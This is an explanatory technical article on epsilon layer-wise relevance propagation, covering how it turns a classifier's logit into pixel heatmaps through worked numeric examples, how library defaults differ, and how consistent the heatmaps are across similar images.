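# Epsilon-LRP: how it turns a network's output into a pixel heatmap, and how consistent those heatmaps are

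## What a relevance heatmap shows

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It takes the score the network gave to one class, such as "cat", and passes it back through the network layer by layer until every pixel of the image has a share. Colouring each pixel by its share produces a heatmap. Epsilon-LRP, one of the earliest versions, is named after a small constant, epsilon, in the formula that splits the score.

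Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. People want pixel-level explanations because a classifier can be right for the wrong reasons, which accuracy figures rarely reveal. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs.

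### From pixels to a logit

An image classifier takes in numbers, three per pixel for a colour photograph, and puts out one number per class. Between the two lie layers of neurons. A neuron k receives the outputs, or activations, a_j of the neurons j in the layer below and multiplies each by a weight w_jk. The product z_jk = a_j w_jk is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k. The sum of all these contributions plus a constant, the bias b_k, is the pre-activation z_k. An activation function then turns z_k into the neuron's own output. In most of the networks that LRP researchers have studied this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone:

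a_k = max(0, z_k), where z_k = Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k

With contributions of 3 and −2, the neuron outputs 0.5 if its bias is −0.5, and 0 if its bias is −1.5. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. VGG-16, a standard test network, has 16 layers and 138 million weights. Samek and colleagues calculate that it performs about 15.5 billion elementary operations to classify one image of 224 × 224 pixels.

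The last layer has no ReLU. Its outputs are the logits, the raw scores for each class, which the softmax function converts into probabilities that add up to one. LRP normally starts from the logit of one chosen class. A probability would be a more awkward starting point because the probability of "cat" rises whenever the logit for "dog" falls, even if the logit for "cat" stays the same.

The heatmap depends on which class is being explained. Bach and colleagues explained a network's scores for the classes "4" and "9" on an image of a handwritten 4. The blank space at the open top of the digit had positive relevance for "4" and negative relevance for "9", since a 9 would have a stroke there.

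### Where the score came from, and what would change it

A relevance heatmap is meant to show how much of a network's score came from each pixel. This is easily confused with how the score would change if the pixel changed. Using the example of a car detector, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish between asking "what makes this image a car?" and asking what makes it more or less of a car. Sensitivity analysis, which takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, addresses the second question.

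A linear classifier, which has no hidden layers and no ReLU, shows how far apart the answers can be. Its score is

f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + b

and the relevance of pixel i is simply its term in the sum, R_i = w_i x_i. Take an image of three pixels and a bias of 0.3, which gives a score of 1.8:

| Pixel | Value x | Weight w | Relevance w·x | With the bias spread evenly | Shared by absolute size |
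|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.36 |
| Sum | | | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The score is most sensitive to pixel 2, where a rise of 0.1 would add 0.5. But pixel 2 is nearly dark in this image, so it contributed only a third as much to the score as pixel 1. The sensitivities in this example are the weights, so unlike the relevances, they are the same for every image.

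Relevance is the share of the output score that a method assigns to a pixel or neuron. It is positive for evidence that supports the class and negative for evidence against it. Samek and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates city scenes from everything else, where buildings and cars should have positive relevance and trees negative.

Even this exact case involves two choices. The relevances w·x add up to 1.5, and the missing 0.3 is the bias, which belongs to no pixel. One can leave it out or divide it equally among the pixels, as Bach and colleagues did for their linear example. The second choice is the reference point. The product w·x measures each pixel against zero, so a pixel with that value gets no relevance whatever its weight. Shifting all the pixel values by a constant and correcting the bias to match changes the relevances but not the classifier's scores. For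 some of their digit experiments, Bach and colleagues coded white as −1 and black as 1 to favour evidence from both colours, which is partly why the blank top of the 4 could hold relevance. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that epsilon-LRP has the same implicit zero reference in ReLU networks.

### Why a deep network has no single correct division

LRP extends the linear idea to many layers by requiring that relevance add up to the same total in every layer, a property called conservation.

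Σ_pixels R_i = … = Σ_j R_j = Σ_k R_k = f(x)

Montavon and colleagues compare this conservation of relevance to electric current, which divides at each junction of a circuit without any being lost. In practice, biases and epsilon absorb some relevance, so the equality is usually approximate. Because relevance is conserved, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) can describe an LRP heatmap as the network's decision rewritten as a sum over pixels.

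Adding up to the right total is a weak test, though. The last column of the table divides the full score of 1.8 in proportion to the absolute size of each term. This conserves the total, but it gives pixel 3 positive relevance even though pixel 3 lowered the score. Bach and colleagues used this formula as a counterexample to show that a decomposition that conserves the total isn't necessarily unique or meaningful.

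A linear classifier's output is a sum of separate terms, which at least give grounds for rejecting an odd division of credit among the inputs, but a deep network's output has no such terms. Suppose a single ReLU neuron computes max(0, x + y − 5), with x = 3 and y = 4. Its output is 2. Setting either input to zero makes the output zero, so by that test each input was responsible for all of it, and the two credits add up to 4. The credit could instead be split evenly or in the ratio 3 to 4, but the neuron's computation gives no reason to prefer either. Samek and colleagues make the same point with the product x·y, where the two inputs matter only jointly. A deep network combines many thousands of such interactions.

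One could treat the network as if it were linear and multiply each pixel's value by the derivative of the score at that pixel. For a ReLU network without biases, these products add up exactly to the score. Samek and colleagues object that the reference point behind this calculation is usually far from the actual image, which produces spurious negative relevance. Other methods use different reference points or divide the score differently, and their results differ considerably. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean that both methods ranked the inputs identically). Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy all of a short list of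 reasonable requirements, and they conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. That seems right, and it means a heatmap is correct only relative to the rule that produced it.

### Turning relevance into colours

Drawing the heatmap involves further choices. A colour image has three relevance values per pixel, one for each channel, and the usual step is to sum them, which preserves the total. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) studied networks that detect disease and damage in barley grains, and compared some alternatives: the mean of the three values, the largest, the largest in absolute size, and the root mean square. The last two are never negative, so a pixel that counted against the class looks just like one that counted for it.

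The relevance scores are then mapped to colours. The example code for Zennit, a software library for LRP, sums relevance over the channels and applies a symmetric scale centred on zero. One of Zennit's built-in scales runs from blue through white to red. Some researchers plot absolute values instead, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) uses both styles in its experiments. Readers need to know which style a published heatmap uses, because red may mean "evidence for" in one and only "important" in the other.

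Whoever draws the heatmap must also choose which relevance value gets the strongest colour. Bach and colleagues divided each heatmap's values by the largest absolute value among them, so that they all lay between −1 and 1. Every heatmap then has vivid colours, but the colours can't be compared between images. Suppose the largest absolute relevance is 4 in one image and 0.4 in another. A pixel with relevance 0.4 appears at a tenth of full strength in the first heatmap and at full strength in the second. A single extreme value can also make all the other pixels in its heatmap look faint.

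Tětková and colleagues recommend one shared scale for a whole set of heatmaps, with full strength set at the 99th percentile instead of the maximum to reduce the effect of outliers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2019) also uses a shared scale for its heatmaps of neighbouring tissue tiles, but sets it by the maximum over all tiles. Even on a shared scale, the strength of a heatmap depends on the logit. Under conservation, an image with a logit of 20 has four times as much relevance to distribute as an image with a logit of 5, so the same spatial pattern will look four times as strong.

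### Three senses of pixel-wise consistency

Pixel-wise consistency is the degree to which comparable images receive comparable relevance at corresponding pixels. Two reviews of how researchers evaluate explanations, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), instead use "consistency" to mean that identical inputs get identical explanations, and call the property for similar inputs "continuity". Epsilon-LRP is consistent in the reviews' sense because it involves no randomness, so the same network, image, class and epsilon always give the same heatmap. The requirements for images that differ are harder to meet and take three forms.

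One concerns nearly identical images. Change every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small to see, and the logit will normally hardly move; the heatmap should hardly move either. Montavon and colleagues measure failures of this continuity by the largest value, over all pairs of images x and x′, of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The numerator adds up the absolute changes in relevance over all pixels, and the denominator is the ordinary distance between the two images. A large value means that somewhere a tiny change in the image causes a large change in the heatmap. Because the measure is a maximum, a single pair of images can make it large even if the heatmaps are stable nearly everywhere else.

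A looser requirement is that heatmaps be consistent across different images of the same class. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Method* (2021), people looked at heatmaps for several correctly classified photographs of one kind of bird and rated how far they agreed that the maps focused on the same parts. In such a test, "corresponding pixels" has to mean corresponding body parts, because the beak is in a different place in every photograph. Coordinates are comparable only for aligned images, such as the barley grains, which the imaging system rotated and centred. Bach and colleagues called their explanations of handwritten digits consistent across networks and samples, but they judged this by eye from case studies. It is also unclear how much the heatmaps should agree. A network might recognise one bird by its beak and another, photographed from behind, by its tail, in which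 case the heatmaps should differ.

The remaining form uses altered copies of one image, where the correspondence between pixels is known exactly. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, distinguish two cases. After a change of brightness, hue or saturation the heatmap should stay as it was. After a rotation, shift or rescaling it should move with the image. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, write the condition for moving images as

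A(t(X), y) ≈ t(A(X, y))

where X is the image, y the class, t the alteration and A the heatmap. To test it for a rotation, one rotates the heatmap of the original and compares it with the heatmap of the rotated image. Tětková and Hansen make the comparison by correlation and by the overlap between the 1,000 most relevant pixels in each. Neither measure depends on the overall scale of the relevances, which avoids the normalisation problem.

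A poor result on any of these tests can mean either that the method is unstable or that the network used different evidence. Jiao and colleagues note that a network can switch to another region of the picture after a flip or rotation even when its predicted class stays the same, and a faithful heatmap should then show the switch. Telling the two causes apart requires a separate kind of test, which removes the supposedly relevant pixels and measures how the score changes.

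## How the epsilon rule passes relevance from the output to the pixels

LRP starts with a forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the network on the image. The software stores every activation, because the activations determine how relevance will divide in the backward pass. At the start of the backward pass, the output neuron of the chosen class has relevance equal to its logit, and every other output neuron has zero.

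In *Tutorial*, a programming guide to LRP, Montavon (2016) explains how VGG-16 classified a photograph of a castle. The logit for "castle" is 11.0, followed by "church" at 9.5 and "monastery" at 9.4. Montavon's code keeps the 11.0 and sets the other 999 logits to zero before the backward pass. For misclassified images, Samek and colleagues suggest starting from the correct label instead, which shows what evidence the network found for it.

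### Sharing in proportion to contributions

Bach and colleagues describe the backward pass as a set of messages. Each neuron k sends a portion of its relevance, R_k, to every neuron j that feeds into it. These portions must add up to R_k, and the relevance of j is the sum of the portions it receives. These two conditions guarantee conservation but don't fix the size of each portion, so LRP is a family of formulas.

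The simplest of them, LRP-0, makes each portion proportional to the contribution that j made in the forward pass:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / z_k) · R_k

Here z_jk is the contribution of neuron j to neuron k, and z_k is the pre-activation of k. Their ratio is the fraction of k's sum that came from j. R_k is known from the previous step, and Σ_k adds up the portions from all the upper neurons that j feeds into.

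A network with two pixels, two hidden neurons and no biases is enough to show the arithmetic:

h_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2)

h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2)

f = h_1 + 2·h_2

For pixel values of 2 and 1, the hidden activations are 3 and 1, and the logit is 3 + 2 = 5. The backward pass starts with a relevance of 5 at the output. The hidden neurons contributed 3 and 2 to the logit, so they receive relevances of 3 and 2.

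The next step divides each hidden neuron's relevance between the pixels. The pixels contributed 2 and 1 to h_1, whose pre-activation is 3, so its relevance of 3 splits into 2 and 1. They contributed 2 and −1 to h_2, whose pre-activation is 1, so its relevance of 2 splits into (2/1)·2 = 4 and (−1/1)·2 = −2. Adding the portions gives pixel 1 a relevance of 2 + 4 = 6 and pixel 2 a relevance of 1 − 2 = −1, which still total 5.

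Pixel 2 gets negative relevance because it lowered h_2's sum, which was still positive overall. Bach and colleagues note that LRP-0 always reverses the sign of relevance for an input whose contribution has the opposite sign to the total of the neuron above it. With both hidden neurons active, f simplifies to 3x_1 − x_2. Its two terms, 6 and −1, match the pixels' relevances and the result of gradient × input.

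The ReLU doesn't appear in the formula because LRP passes relevance through it unchanged, but it affects relevance indirectly by setting the activations. If the pixel values were 1 and 2 instead, h_2 would have a pre-activation of −1 and an activation of zero, so it would contribute nothing to the output and receive no relevance. The logit would be 3, and the pixels would get relevance 1 and 2, all through h_1. Bach and colleagues also used networks with hyperbolic tangent activations, and the same formula worked without modification.

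### Why epsilon goes into the denominator

LRP-0 divides by the pre-activation, which can be very small even when the contributions are large. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 5 and −4.99, which leave a pre-activation of 0.01, and suppose its relevance is 0.02. LRP-0 sends its inputs relevances of 10 and −9.98. They add up to 0.02 as they should, but each is about 500 times as large as the relevance that the neuron had to distribute. Bach and colleagues give this lack of an upper bound as their reason for introducing a stabiliser, epsilon:

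R_j = Σ_k z_jk / (z_k + ε·sign(z_k)) · R_k

The user chooses the positive constant ε. The factor sign(z_k) is 1 when z_k is positive or zero, and −1 when z_k is negative. The denominator therefore moves away from zero, and its absolute value is at least ε. In the example, ε = 0.01 halves the two portions to 5 and −4.99, and ε = 1 reduces them to about 0.099 and −0.099.

Without the sign factor, adding epsilon to a negative denominator could bring it to or near zero, which epsilon is meant to prevent. For example, a second class in the small network could have the logit h_1 − 4h_2 = 3 − 4 = −1. Adding ε = 1 would make the denominator zero, and adding ε = 2 would make it 1, which would reverse the sign of every portion. With the sign factor and ε = 1, the denominator is −2, and the hidden neurons receive 1.5 and −2, half of the 3 and −4 they would get from LRP-0.

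Published formulas differ in how they treat the sign of epsilon. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (Arbabzadah, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) uses the mathematical sign function, which is usually defined as zero at zero, so the formula as written still divides by zero when z_k is exactly zero. tdhook, a Python library that adapts its LRP rules from Zennit, avoids this by counting zero as positive, as Bach and colleagues did. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* and Montavon's code both add epsilon without a sign. Omitting the sign makes no difference in the hidden layers of a ReLU network, because a neuron with a negative pre-activation has no relevance to share, but it can matter for a negative logit or a layer without a ReLU.

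### Where the missing relevance goes

With ε = 1, the output neuron of the small network divides by 6 instead of 5. The hidden neurons receive (3/6)·5 = 2.5 and (2/6)·5 ≈ 1.67. Then h_1 divides by 4 and sends the pixels 1.25 and 0.625, and h_2 divides by 2 and sends them 1.67 and −0.83. Pixel 1 ends up with about 2.92 and pixel 2 with about −0.21. They add up to 2.71, so 2.29 of the original 5 is missing.

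Each neuron has lost a part of its relevance. Without biases, a neuron passes on the fraction

|z_k| / (|z_k| + ε)

and epsilon absorbs the rest.

| Neuron | Pre-activation | Relevance received | Fraction passed on | Relevance passed on | Absorbed by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 5 | 5/6 | 4.17 | 0.83 |
| h_1 | 3 | 2.5 | 3/4 | 1.88 | 0.63 |
| h_2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1/2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Sum | | | | | 2.29 |

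The loss is proportionally greatest at h_2, which has the smallest pre-activation. Samek and colleagues describe epsilon as absorbing relevance where a neuron's contributions are weak or contradictory. The contributions to h_2 are contradictory, since its inputs contributed 2 and −1, which largely cancel.

Samek and colleagues also give the loss a meaning, using a framework called deep Taylor decomposition. In this framework, each step of LRP explains how a neuron's activation differs from its value at a reference point. The reference for LRP-0 is an input of zero. The reference for epsilon-LRP is a scaled-down copy of the actual input, with scaling factor

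δ = ε / (a_k + ε)

For h_2 with ε = 1 this is 1/2, so the reference is the pixel pair (1, 0.5), halfway between black and the actual values. At that reference, h_2 would have an activation of 0.5. Epsilon-LRP explains only the rise from 0.5 to 1, so half of the relevance disappears. Samek and colleagues argue that a closer reference point puts the explanation in better context and makes it more stable. Their argument supports using a nonzero epsilon but doesn't determine how large it should be.

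Arbabzadah and colleagues mention that the total can be restored by rescaling the relevances after each layer so that their sum stays the same. In the small network, the pixels would then get about 5.38 and −0.38, which add up to 5. But the epsilon rule is linear in the relevance it distributes, so rescaling between layers only multiplies every pixel's relevance by the same number. Pixel 2 has −7% of the relevance of pixel 1 with or without the correction, and the two heatmaps look identical once each has its own colour scale. LRP-0 gives −17%, a ratio that rescaling can't recover because it doesn't undo the uneven losses at individual neurons.

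### Biases absorb relevance too, or add it

Even LRP-0 conserves relevance exactly only if there are no biases. The pre-activation z_k includes the bias, so the contributions from the neurons below don't add up to z_k. Samek and colleagues treat the bias as an extra input with a constant activation of one. It receives a share of the relevance like any other input, but no pixel feeds into it, so that share never reaches the heatmap.

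Suppose h_2 has a bias of 1. Its activation rises from 1 to 2, and the logit rises from 5 to 7. LRP-0 gives h_2 a relevance of 4, which splits into 4 for pixel 1, −2 for pixel 2 and 2 for the bias. Adding the portions from h_1 again gives the pixels relevances of 6 and −1, so the heatmap is unchanged although the logit is 2 higher.

A negative bias has the opposite effect. With a bias of −0.5, the activation of h_2 is 0.5 and the logit is 4. The pixels still get 6 and −1, so their sum of 5 exceeds the score it is supposed to explain. Bach and colleagues accordingly speak of relevance that the bias either absorbs or injects. For a neuron with positive pre-activation, they give the fraction that reaches the inputs as

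1 − (b_k + ε) / (z_k + ε)

where b_k is the bias. In this formula a positive bias and epsilon reduce the total in the same way. They differ in that the bias belongs to the trained network and epsilon is the user's choice.

As with the linear classifier, one can leave the bias share out or spread it over the inputs. Zennit can set the bias to zero during the backward pass. In the example with a bias of 1, this changes the denominator for h_2 from 2 to 1 and doubles the portions h_2 sends to the pixels. The pixels then get 10 and −3, which add up to the full logit of 7. However, both the positive and the negative relevance have grown, and pixel 2 now looks like much stronger evidence against the class.

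### Convolution, pooling and the pixel layer

The small network connects every pixel to every hidden neuron. Image classifiers mostly use convolutional layers, where each neuron takes input from a small patch and neurons at different positions share weights. The formula stays the same because a convolution is still a weighted sum. Each neuron divides its relevance among the inputs in its patch, and an input's total relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the patches that contain it. In VGG-16, whose first layer has 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, a pixel away from the border receives relevance from 9 × 64 = 576 neurons.

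Pooling layers shrink the image by summarising small blocks of activations. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so LRP-0 and the epsilon rule apply to it directly. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each block, can be handled in more than one way. Samek and colleagues give all the relevance to the largest activation, while Montavon's code treats the layer as average pooling during the backward pass.

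For a block with activations 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a relevance of 8, the first approach gives 8, 0, 0 and 0, and the second gives 4, 3, 1 and 0. If the second activation rose from 3 to 4.1, the first approach would move all 8 units of relevance to it, while the second would give the two largest activations about 3.5 and 3.6. Sharing is steadier, but it assigns relevance to activations that the pooling layer discarded in the forward pass. Two implementations of epsilon-LRP that handle pooling differently can therefore produce different heatmaps for the same network and the same epsilon. Networks with batch normalisation need a further step, usually merging the normalisation into the neighbouring layer before LRP begins.

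The pixels are a special case because, unlike ReLU activations, their values can be negative. Before an image enters VGG-16, Montavon's code subtracts an average value from each colour channel and divides by a measure of spread. The epsilon rule's reference value of zero then represents the average colour instead of black, so the rule would give no relevance to a pixel of exactly that colour. Montavon stops the ordinary rules one layer above the pixels and uses a separate formula for the last step, which accounts for the lowest and highest possible pixel values. Bach and colleagues used one formula for every layer, including the last step to the pixels.

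### LRP as a modified backward pass

Computing the portions one by one would be slow in a network with millions of connections. Montavon's guide reduces each layer to four operations on whole lists of numbers:

1. Compute the pre-activations and add epsilon.
2. Divide each upper neuron's relevance by the result, giving s_k.
3. Send these ratios back through the weights, giving c_j = Σ_k w_jk s_k.
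4. Multiply by the activations, giving R_j = a_j c_j.

For the lower layer of the small network with ε = 1, the first operation gives 4 and 2. The second gives 2.5/4 = 0.625 and 1.67/2 ≈ 0.833. The weights from pixel 1 are 1 and 1, and those from pixel 2 are 1 and −1, so the third operation gives 1.458 and −0.208. Multiplying by the pixel values 2 and 1 gives 2.92 and −0.21, as before.

The third operation is the same one that neural network software uses to compute gradients during training. Existing code can therefore carry it out, including the details of convolution, by computing the gradient of Σ_k z_k s_k with the s_k held constant. According to Samek and colleagues, each explanation takes about as much computation as one backward pass, so a graphics processor can produce hundreds of heatmaps per second.

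Libraries go further and replace the gradient computation inside the network. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* explains that its rules attach small functions called hooks to each layer, which intercept the normal gradient and substitute the LRP formula. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, also uses hooks. By default, it applies the epsilon rule to fully connected, convolutional, pooling and batch-normalisation layers and passes relevance unchanged through ReLUs. Captum stops with an error if it has no rule for a layer type.

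Captum can also report a "convergence delta", the logit minus the sum of the pixel relevances. In the small network with ε = 1, it would be 2.29. Captum's documentation attributes a non-zero delta to rules with an epsilon, but in a network with biases, the delta can also include the relevance assigned to the biases. A large delta is therefore not necessarily a sign of a programming error, and a small one is no evidence that the relevance went to the right pixels. The documentation also describes the returned relevances as normalised to sum to one, but the code multiplies them by the output score before returning them. Comparing the strength of heatmaps across libraries therefore requires knowing whether each library returns normalised relevances or scales them by the output score.

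### Tiny epsilon and large epsilon

Researchers use epsilon for two different purposes. Arbabzadah and colleagues use it only to prevent division by zero, which can occur even in well-behaved networks. For example, a pooling block in which every activation is zero has a pre-activation of exactly zero and no relevance, and a computer can't evaluate 0/0. Adding any positive number prevents this, and a very small one has almost no effect on the other neurons.

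A large epsilon acts as a filter. The fraction |z_k| / (|z_k| + ε) is close to one for neurons with pre-activations far above ε and close to zero for those far below it, so weakly activated neurons largely drop out of the explanation. The small network shows what this does to a heatmap:

| ε | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum | Pixel 2 relative to pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LRP-0) | 6 | −1 | 5 | −17% |
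| 0.01 | 5.94 | −0.98 | 4.96 | −17% |
| 1 | 2.92 | −0.21 | 2.71 | −7% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.29 | +6% |

As ε grows, the relevance passed back through h_2 shrinks faster than the relevance passed back through h_1, so the evidence against the class fades. The relevance of pixel 2 reaches zero at ε = 3 and is positive above that, even though the pixel enters the score as −x_2. Normalising the colours hides the drop in total relevance, but the change of sign remains visible.

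Bach and colleagues saw a similar loss of negative evidence in a real network. They made heatmaps for photographs using a pre-trained classifier with 1,000 categories, once with ε = 0.01 and once with ε = 100. The small value gave the most finely grained heatmaps with the most negative relevance, and the large value gave coarser, more positive ones. They argue that a small pre-activation often results from large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel. LRP-0 turns these into large portions of relevance of both signs, and epsilon suppresses them. They call the argument qualitative and checked it on only a small number of images. The example of h_2 makes it plausible, but whether the removed relevance was noise or real counter-evidence depends on the network.

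Bach and colleagues set epsilon to zero for their handwritten digits because a nonzero epsilon makes relevance leak away, particularly when they explained a class other than the true one. One possible reason is that the output neuron passes on a smaller share of its relevance when its logit is small, as it may be for such a class. With ε = 1, a logit of 5 passes on 83% of its relevance, but a logit of 0.2 passes on only 17%.

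Published values of epsilon vary by several orders of magnitude. The default is 10⁻⁶ in Zennit, tdhook and Julia-XAI, and 0.01 in the R package innsight. Samek and colleagues used 0.001 for a network that processes the words of a question. Montavon's code sets epsilon in proportion to the root mean square of the layer's pre-activations, a measure of their typical size, with a factor of 0.1 for a small digit network and 0.25 for the middle layers of VGG-16. Elsewhere the code adds only 10⁻⁹ to prevent division by zero. It combines epsilon-LRP with LRP-0 in the upper layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the lower ones, a combination called a composite.

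The effect of these values depends on the size of the pre-activation:

| ε | Where used | Passed on if z = 1 | Passed on if z = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Default in Zennit, tdhook, Julia-XAI | over 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 0.001 | Samek and colleagues, word network | 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.01 | Bach and colleagues, photographs; innsight default | 99% | 50% |
| 0.1 × typical size | Montavon, digits | 91% | 9% |
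| 0.25 × typical size | Montavon, VGG-16 | 80% | 4% |
| 100 | Bach and colleagues, photographs | 1% | 0.01% |

(The rows for Montavon assume a typical size of 1.)

These losses compound with depth. Montavon's VGG-16 code uses the factor 0.25 in eight successive convolutional and pooling layers. If each layer passed on 80% of the relevance it received, about 17% would be left after the eighth.

A study that reports "epsilon-LRP" results with a default epsilon of 10⁻⁶ has in effect tested LRP-0. According to Zennit's documentation, users sometimes choose higher values, so epsilon is not always just a stabiliser. To know which method produced a heatmap, a reader needs the value of epsilon and, if that value is fixed, the scale of the network's pre-activations. An epsilon of 1 filters strongly if the pre-activations are around 0.5 and weakly if they are around 50.

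A fixed ε also makes heatmaps less consistent between images, because a change in brightness alone can alter their pattern. If both pixel values in the small network double, to 4 and 2, every activation doubles, the logit becomes 10, and LRP-0 gives relevances of 12 and −2, the same pattern at twice the strength. With a fixed ε of 1, the relevances are about 7.97 and −0.87. The share of the logit that reaches the pixels rises from 54% to 71%, and pixel 2's relevance goes from −7% to −11% of pixel 1's. An ε proportional to the typical pre-activation also doubles, so the pattern stays the same. In networks with biases, activations don't scale exactly with brightness, so a proportional ε preserves the pattern only approximately.

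## Why a pixel's relevance can jump between nearly identical images

A change in brightness alters an epsilon-LRP heatmap gradually, but other changes, too small to see, can reverse the sign of a pixel's relevance while the logit barely moves. This happens because LRP-0 always gives the same result as gradient × input in ReLU networks, as long as the denominators in LRP-0 include the biases. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel. On the small network with two pixels, both methods gave 6 and −1.

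### LRP-0 is gradient × input in a ReLU network

The proof follows one ratio back through the network: a neuron's relevance divided by its activation, c_k = R_k / a_k. At the output, relevance and activation both equal the logit, so the ratio is 1. Dividing the LRP-0 formula by a_j gives the ratio for a neuron j one layer down:

c_j = Σ_k w_jk · R_k / z_k

For an active ReLU neuron, the activation a_k equals the pre-activation z_k, so R_k / z_k is the same as c_k. An inactive neuron has no relevance and adds nothing. That leaves a sum over the active neurons only:

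c_j = Σ_k w_jk · c_k

The chain rule of calculus gives the same formula for the derivative of the logit with respect to a_j, because a ReLU has a slope of 1 when active and 0 when inactive. The derivative of the logit with respect to itself is also 1. The ratio and the derivative start from the same value and obey the same formula, so they are equal in every layer, and for pixel i

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

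Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues published this result in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). They chained two layers together and observed that the middle neuron's activation cancels, because it is a denominator in one step and a numerator in the next. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues extended the proof to other activation functions. They showed that LRP follows the chain rule with g(z)/z in place of the slope g′(z), where g is the activation function and z is its input. For a ReLU, both are 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. Both proofs treat epsilon as negligible.

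The step from z_k to a_k is valid only if z_k includes the bias. When h_2 had a bias of 1, LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator gave the pixels relevances of 6 and −1, which still equal gradient × input. Setting the bias to zero in the backward pass gave 10 and −3, which do not equal it. Sarpong and Commey list the equality between LRP-0 and gradient × input for ReLU networks without biases. That condition is stricter than the proof needs, because only conservation requires the absence of biases.

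Whether epsilon-LRP is equivalent to gradient × input also depends on how the code handles max pooling. Shrikumar and colleagues assume that each pooling neuron passes all its relevance to the input with the largest activation, as a gradient would. Code that treats the layer as average pooling in the backward pass no longer computes gradient × input.

### One ReLU switches off

As long as a change to the image leaves the same neurons active, a ReLU network behaves like a linear classifier, and its derivatives stay constant. When a neuron switches on or off, the derivatives jump, although the logit itself changes smoothly. In the small network, h_2 = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) switches where the two pixels are equal. Two images on either side of that line show the effect:

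| | Image (1.01, 1) | Image (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| h_1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| h_2 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Logit | 2.03 | 2.01 |
| Pixel 1, LRP-0 | 3.03 | 1 |
| Pixel 2, LRP-0 | −1 | 1.01 |
| Pixel 1, ε = 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| Pixel 2, ε = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The logit falls by only 1%, but under LRP-0, pixel 2 goes from evidence against the class to half of the evidence for it. Because the network is invented, these figures show only that such jumps are possible. Experiments are needed to measure how much the heatmaps of trained networks change.

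In the first image, h_2 has a relevance of only 0.02, but epsilon-LRP splits this into 2.02 for pixel 1 and −2 for pixel 2. As the two pixel values get closer, h_2's relevance approaches zero, while the two portions stay close to 2 and −2. When h_2 switches off, both portions drop to zero. The logit hardly changes because it depends on their sum, which was already nearly zero.

More generally, when neuron k switches, the relevance of pixel i jumps by

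x_i · (∂z_k/∂x_i) · (∂f/∂a_k)

For pixel 2 this is 1 · (−1) · 2 = −2. None of the three factors shrinks as the neuron nears its threshold. Montavon and colleagues measure continuity by dividing the change in the heatmap by the change in the image, which gives 4.04 / 0.0141, or about 286, for these two images. Reducing the difference between the pixels from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the score to about 2,800, and the score has no upper limit.

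One way to check which heatmap is right is to set pixel 2 to zero and run the network again. The logit rises from 2.03 to 3.03 for the first image and from 2.01 to 3 for the second, so the pixel was lowering the score by about 1 in both cases. LRP-0's heatmap reflects this only for the first image. In the second, pixel 2 lowers the score by keeping h_2 inactive, and an inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. Shrikumar and colleagues make the same criticism of gradient-based methods, arguing that a ReLU can carry information even when it does not fire.

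They proposed a different method, DeepLIFT, which compares every activation with its value for a reference image. A later paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), lists as one of DeepLIFT's advantages that it avoids artefacts caused by discontinuous gradients. That advantage depends on the network and the reference. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the same result as epsilon-LRP with a negligible epsilon if the network has ReLUs but no biases and the reference image is all zeros. Under those conditions, DeepLIFT would show the same jump on the small network.

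### Epsilon turns the jump into a slope

With epsilon in the denominator, the formula for the ratio c_j gains one factor:

c_j = Σ_k w_jk · z_k / (z_k + ε) · c_k

A neuron without a bias passes on the fraction |z| / (|z| + ε) of the relevance it receives. This fraction scales the contribution of every path from the output to the pixels that runs through the neuron. A pixel's relevance is therefore its value times a sum over all active paths to it, where each path contributes the product of its weights and these fractions. The same formula holds in networks with biases if the denominators include the biases.

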